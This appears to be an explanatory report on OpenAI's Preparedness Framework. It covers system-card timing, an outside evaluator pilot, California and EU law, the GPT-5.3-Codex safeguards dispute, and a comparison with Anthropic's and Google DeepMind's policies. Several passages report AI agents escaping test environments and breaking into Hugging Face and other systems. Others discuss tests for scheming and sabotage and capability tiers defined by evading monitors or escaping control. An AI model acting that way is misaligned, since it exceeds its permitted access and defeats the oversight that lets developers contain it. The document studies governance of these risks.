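OpenAI can summarise or redact any of this where necessary, for example to protect its intellectual property or avoid helping attackers, and it doesn't have to say how much it has left out. It also doesn't have to publish the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report or the advisory group's recommendation.

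The framework does not define "major". It lists the deployments that need an internal review, including new frontier models and significant changes to existing ones, but does not say that all of these count as major. OpenAI could therefore review a model internally and publish nothing about it. The framework also sets no deadline for publication, so a card that appeared three months after a launch would technically comply. Laws in California and the EU now impose separate reporting duties.

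An employee who thinks OpenAI has broken the policy can report it internally. OpenAI promises to investigate and to take corrective action if the report proves true, but it doesn't promise to tell the public. Outsiders would therefore probably not hear about a violation unless the employee told someone outside the company.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 framework was a little more specific about timing. OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for six models and products, including GPT-4o and deep research. But it published the system cards for those two after launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its card in August. It released deep research to paying customers at the start of February 2025 and published the card later that month.

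Late publication matters because outsiders can't question a safety argument they haven't seen. The public had been using GPT-4o for nearly three months when OpenAI disclosed that the model was borderline Medium risk for persuasion.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card a day before it published the new framework. Business Insider's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* noted that this departed from OpenAI's usual practice and had drawn criticism. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

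This argument is reasonable for severe harm. OpenAI released o3, a more capable reasoning model, two days after GPT-4.1 and rated it below High in all three categories. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in each, it was very unlikely to be High. But OpenAI published no scores that would let anyone confirm this, and it alone decided what counted as a frontier model. System cards also report ordinary problems, such as how often a model makes things up or a jailbreak succeeds, which matter to users whether or not the model is at the frontier.

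### System cards in 2026

OpenAI now collects its cards on a website devoted to deployment safety. The site marks cards for systems that are no longer in use and directs readers to the current one. But it lists the o3 card as published on 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released o3. This is surely a clerical error, but readers need accurate dates to check whether a card was late.

Each of the main 2026 releases covered here seems to have had a card, and the cards have become more detailed. For example, OpenAI published its thresholds for several biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. It corrected that card within a week. Outside results continue to appear alongside OpenAI's own. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, in which Apollo tested the model for deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release versions.

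The disputes of 2026 have been more about what outsiders can see inside the company. A system card describes a model that OpenAI has decided to release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in internal tests. METR's investigation of that incident was originally planned as just two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited METR back twice because the first set of data had limitations.

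### Four assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles. One of the principles gave OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors published them.

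The pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November has four participants. The table draws on OpenAI's description, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
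|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a further test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
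| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |

These assessors can see information that isn't in any system card. Transluce's staff, for example, will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, to models' unedited written reasoning, and to records of earlier training and tests. Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

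OpenAI still controls much of the process. It approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The assessors have some protection against abuse of these powers. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

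Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes directly to the committee. This may be the most useful part of its agreement, because the committee, which otherwise depends on company staff for information, will hear about internal models from people who don't work for OpenAI.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole pilot in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone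 else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Conversations with employees matter because an assessor who sees only the documents OpenAI has selected may not know what is missing. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said of employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

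OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he thought the pilot fell well short of Altman's pledge. He was least convinced by Goodfire's role, which looked to him like contract work for OpenAI. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

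By early December, Apollo was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had planned to examine training, testing, internal use and the detectability of a model's reasoning. With such narrow access, it might not be able to reach a firm conclusion even about training. Apollo could say so publicly because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work.

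### How far the pilot replaces the promised audits

In some ways the pilot goes further than the audits OpenAI promised in 2023. Those audits would have checked results OpenAI had already produced, whereas METR can search a training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce's review of the alignment tests is similar to the outside examination of methods that OpenAI had promised, and METR's planned work on monitors would check a safeguard.

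But the 2023 promise covered the scorecard, the ratings that decide which rules apply to a model. The pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI rated a model correctly in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

The gap is widest in self-improvement, where almost all the evidence is internal. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in September without publishing an estimate of how much faster its researchers were working. METR published an assessment of this question for Anthropic in November. A similar study at OpenAI would test the rating better than anything in the current pilot.

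## Can anyone outside OpenAI enforce the framework?

Publishing the Preparedness Framework did not in itself give anyone outside OpenAI the power to enforce it. Since January 2026, though, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the European Union can now fine developers that break its AI rules. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to satisfy both, so most of the promises in the Preparedness Framework are probably still voluntary.

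### "Will", "may" and "could"

The commitments in the 2025 framework range from firm promises to suggestions. OpenAI uses different verbs for them:

- It "won't deploy" highly capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk.
- It "will work with third-parties" to test a model, but only if it deems that a release warrants this and such testing is available and feasible.
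- The Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion".
- The appendix lists ways of checking safeguards that OpenAI "could consider", with a warning that the list is not definitive.

How firmly a commitment is worded often matters less than who decides whether OpenAI has met its condition. "Won't deploy" is a firm promise, but OpenAI decides when the risk is small enough to deploy.

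Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* using affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easier or harder. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it. The researchers sorted passages of the framework by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's leadership, the advisory group or the board committee towards an action. The weakest passages only "allow" an action, stronger ones "encourage" or "request" it, and only those that "demand" or "refuse" it leave no choice.

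They also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk from the research literature, and concluded that OpenAI requests tests for some of the risks in three of the 24 and demands no tests. They found that the framework encourages the release of models with Medium capability and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones against the advisory group's advice. In their tables, only the passage that stops the advisory group from blocking leadership has the strongest rating.

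Some of Coggins and colleagues' criticism is unfair to OpenAI. They argue that the framework can't demand anything partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but any written policy would fail that test, however strict its wording. Their list of risks includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which OpenAI never meant this policy to cover. Their example of a Medium release, o1, came out under the 2023 version of the framework. They also wrote that Altman co-led the board's safety committee, but he had left it a year earlier.

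They are right that the framework provides no outside check on a chief executive who overrides the safety advice. But a law can make a promise binding, and they acknowledged that they had not systematically studied regulation. California's governor signed such a law the month their paper came out.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make misleading statements about whether they have done so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The developer chooses most of what goes into the framework. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The state's attorney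 general can seek civil penalties.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. They send the state confidential summaries instead.

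The maximum fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety policy would probably hurt the company more.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which requires a safety and security framework. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

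### Two frameworks, one of them legal

OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires.

| | 2025 Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
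| Categories | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, except for manipulation, which has none |
| Reports | Results for each "major deployment" | A model report for every covered model; for the most capable ones, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update it |
| Changes | Yearly review, with no duty to publish reasons | Yearly assessment; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |

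A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe under the legal document but not under the Preparedness Framework. However, the legal document does not lower the level of ability that OpenAI treats as dangerous. Its tiers 2 and 3 for biology and cybersecurity repeat OpenAI's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. The document also does not specify which safeguards a model needs at each tier.

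The loss-of-control tiers are newer. A model reaches tier 2 if it can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. It reaches tier 3 if it surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement.

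Under SB 53, OpenAI now has to keep the promises in the Frontier Governance Framework. For example, it must not release a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable, and it must record why it accepted the risk of the models it does release. But the promises are loosely worded and leave OpenAI to decide what risk is acceptable, and OpenAI can change them.

Several of the more demanding promises, including the halt to development at Critical and the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, appear only in the Preparedness Framework. The legal document refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making, and California could argue that this makes the appendix binding too. But the appendix mainly covers who decides, not what protections a model must have.

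A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if OpenAI misleads people about keeping it. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general on its restructuring also give the board's safety committee powers that don't depend on either framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began before the Frontier Governance Framework existed. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the 2025 framework, and therefore the law, with GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

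The argument was about one row of a table in the framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High in cybersecurity. In the risk column, it warns that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

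OpenAI's reading is possible, because the safeguards make most sense as a response to the risk described beside them. But the framework's appendix counts against it. There, OpenAI lists five claims that could show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy exempted a model from the requirement, OpenAI would have little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. Stein-Perlman had also read the rule as having no such exemption in 2025, well before the dispute.

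On the more natural reading, OpenAI needed to make a documented case, supported by tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. It told Nolan that proxy tests and expert judgment, including the advisory group's, had confirmed this. But it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

The other evidence in the card was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it produce new findings even after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular.

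OpenAI was also inconsistent about caution. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it did not apply the same standard to autonomy. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitors checked the models' work only afterwards, and OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

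OpenAI therefore probably broke the rule as written, assuming it used the model internally on a large scale, which seems likely. The breach would be that internal use, not the public release that prompted the complaint.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had put the same safeguards in place. OpenAI has not yet published the clarification it promised.

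The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The dispute exposed a weakness in that approach, because it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague plan.

The group made a second allegation in September, about the Astra releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. OpenAI did publish tests of Astra's alignment and its ability to evade monitors, but it is unclear whether those amount to the assessment OpenAI promised in the Frontier Governance Framework.

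### California's lawsuit

The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI, which had opposed the original bill, later asked California to strengthen the law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state doesn't have to prove that those policies were binding. If OpenAI told customers that it tested models under strict control, knowing that it didn't, the statement itself could be unlawful.

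OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also pointed to the safeguards and technical reports OpenAI had produced since the break-in.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. Counting every customer OpenAI misled could make it far higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. Such an order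 could be stronger than anything in either framework because OpenAI could not rewrite it.

Private groups are taking a similar approach. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask the same court for an order against OpenAI and four other developers. If they succeed, outsiders would not have to wait for the attorney general to act.

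### The European Commission's planned investigation

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked how the companies test and contain their models.

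OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may be hard to apply to tests that OpenAI runs before releasing a model. OpenAI wrote it for models it has released, and only "in some cases" for models it uses internally. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the European Commission could restrict or fine OpenAI over a released model such as Astra but would have much less power over testing before release.

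## How does OpenAI's framework differ from those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

OpenAI's framework is the only one of the three that requires the company to halt development when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Anthropic's policy goes further on outside review, and Google DeepMind's specifies more clearly which attackers its security should stop.

OpenAI still uses the April 2025 version of its framework, while the other two companies have revised theirs more recently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. Neither company appears to have replaced its version by early December.

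The three policies have a lot in common. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, including these three, and lists capability thresholds among their shared components. It doesn't rank the policies, and it uses versions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced.

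| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Levels | High worsens an existing route to severe harm; Critical opens a new one | Four thresholds, two of them for biological and chemical weapons | Critical levels for severe harm; lower "tracked" levels for significant harm in some categories |
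| What a level triggers | Security at High, usually with safeguards before release; a halt at Critical | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | A review of remaining risk before release, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Misaligned models | Safeguards for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity | A separate threshold, with the risk assessed in public reports | A tracked level for stealth and awareness of surroundings |
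| Security | A list of required practices | Current protections as a minimum; higher levels recommended to the industry | A recommended level for each critical threshold |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a designate; the board can reverse it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Outside review | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it; regular security audits | Required for some risk reports; a yearly check on procedure | Where appropriate |
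| Careless competitors | OpenAI may lower safeguards on three conditions | Anthropic won't follow its industry recommendations alone | Their models can make a release more acceptable |
| Changes to the policy | Leadership decides after advice; yearly review | The board approves; Anthropic publishes each change | Corporate bodies review updates; yearly review |

### Anthropic no longer rates whole models

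Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for both models and the protections they needed. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to groups of safeguards and tied these groups to specific capabilities. Since February 2026, it has used ASLs only to describe protections it already has, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all set thresholds by type of danger.

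The three frameworks track different dangers. Anthropic's has no threshold for hacking, so a model like Astra could reach OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level without crossing an equivalent threshold at Anthropic. Google DeepMind has one critical level for hacking and also tracks manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

### A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon

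Suppose a model without protections could guide someone with a science degree through making and releasing a known pathogen, with catastrophic results. All three companies would let development continue and allow a public release if they judged the protections good enough.

OpenAI would rate the model High and would need strong security, plus safeguards it judged sufficient before release.

Anthropic would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include access controls, jailbreak bounties, security measures, and classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will be able to make a strong argument that the model does not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

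Google DeepMind would probably place the model at its critical level for CBRN. The company would then need a safety case before a general release, and would recommend protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. If the likely harm were significant but not severe, the model would be at the tracked level, which doesn't require a safety case.

OpenAI's threshold covers help with creating a weapon, while Anthropic's requires help with both creating or obtaining one and deploying it. A model that could help with production but not release might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's baseline for measuring the model's help is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic doesn't give a baseline year for this threshold.

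The differences are much larger for a model that helps experts design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI would rate it Critical, which requires the company to halt development. Anthropic would extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. Google DeepMind has no higher CBRN level, so it would apply the same process as before, though it could require stronger safeguards.

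### What each company says about stopping

Anthropic once had a broader commitment to stop than OpenAI has now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections.

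Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It now commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, meaning one past its automated research threshold, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
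- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their protections.

Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

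Google DeepMind has no general duty to halt development. For dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. Security is also a condition for continuing development, but the company can accept a lower security level than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate.

OpenAI therefore has the strongest written rule, although it probably didn't follow the exact wording with Astra. The written rules are also a poor guide to when companies slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Neither of the two situations in its policy clearly applied, and the pause covered releases but not development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,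 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down.

### How precisely they describe safeguards

OpenAI has the most detailed guide to testing safeguards, although its lists of claims and tests are only illustrative. Anthropic sets a more definite minimum for protections against biological weapons by promising that they will be at least as strong as the ones it already has. An outsider could in principle compare a new classifier with the old one. Google DeepMind lists safeguards that a release "may include".

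Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. One was to build an internal method that found at least as many ways past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers as all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. These goals are not binding, and Anthropic judges its own progress, but they are easier to check than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

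OpenAI's framework lists the security practices it requires for High models, including multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock and approval from several people for changes to critical infrastructure. An auditor could check these, but the list does not establish whether a foreign intelligence service could still steal the model. Google DeepMind instead uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt that level. Anthropic recommends roughly the same level to the industry without promising to reach it alone.

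The companies also differ over when a model's own behaviour becomes a concern. OpenAI's clearest duty depends on how well a model can hack, so a model that is good at evading monitors but poor at hacking might not trigger it. Google DeepMind's tracked level covers evasion directly. Anthropic considers a system's capacity for sabotage, how much people rely on it, and what it can access. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's triggers fit the danger better than OpenAI's, though Anthropic's agents still escaped from their tests.

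### Three incompatible measures of automated research

Between October and mid-November 2026, all three companies reported on how far AI was speeding up their research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met its automated research threshold. A week later, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in self-improvement.

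Each company measured something different, so these results do not show which company's research was most automated. OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps its researchers compared with 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires either AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Google DeepMind looks for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or for AI that can fully automate the work of any of its teams that work on improving AI.

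Suppose an AI model doubles what researchers get done, but new ideas become so much harder to find that overall progress stays at its old pace. OpenAI could rate the model High because of how much it helps the company's researchers. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count this as crossing its threshold, and Google DeepMind's acceleration level would not apply either.

Anthropic illustrates a doubled pace of progress with an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would give two years' gains in one, or 9² = 81 times. If OpenAI measured progress the same way, the fivefold pace in its Critical definition would give 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, over a full year. Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is therefore much lower than OpenAI's Critical level, though the two companies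 use different baselines.

Anthropic can also meet its threshold without any current model reaching it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its finding that it had met the threshold was based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. OpenAI rates individual models, so its framework has no direct equivalent of a company-wide finding.

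Other terms are just as hard to match. Google DeepMind's "critical" level for biological weapons is closer to OpenAI's High level than to OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, while Google DeepMind gives no figures. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk in terms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

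### Who decides and who checks

All three companies decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. The trust is a group of outsiders who can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's framework has no similar requirement, although the separate agreements of 2025 gave the company's board committee an approval right.

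Google DeepMind doesn't identify its decision-makers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new tracked levels and stronger security but called the governance section "thin" and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's rules on outside review are the strongest of the three. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to assess the risk, an outside expert must review a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic also commits to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. OpenAI's framework doesn't include a check like this. One could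 have helped settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what such a review can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have limited ways to check these conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

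### Competitors and changes to the rules

Google DeepMind has the loosest rule on how competitors' models can affect its release decisions. If another public model is similarly capable and has few protections, the company can conclude that its own release adds little risk. It doesn't have to announce this conclusion or remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI must do both when it formally lowers its safeguards. Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic doesn't have to remain more protective than its competitors. But if it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies on a comparison with competitors to go ahead, it must publish that comparison and explain what it has done to encourage regulation.

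Anthropic has changed its policy much more often than OpenAI has. It issued four more versions between the February rewrite and July 2026, each with a public list of changes. Two of them revised the definition of the automated research threshold. Anthropic said the threshold had been hard to define. That is plausible, but a company can also use such revisions to avoid reaching a limit. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold.

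Anthropic still declared the revised threshold met in November, which is evidence against the suspicion that it revised the threshold to avoid meeting it. By contrast, OpenAI hasn't revised its thresholds since April 2025, but it also hasn't fixed its ambiguous misalignment rule.
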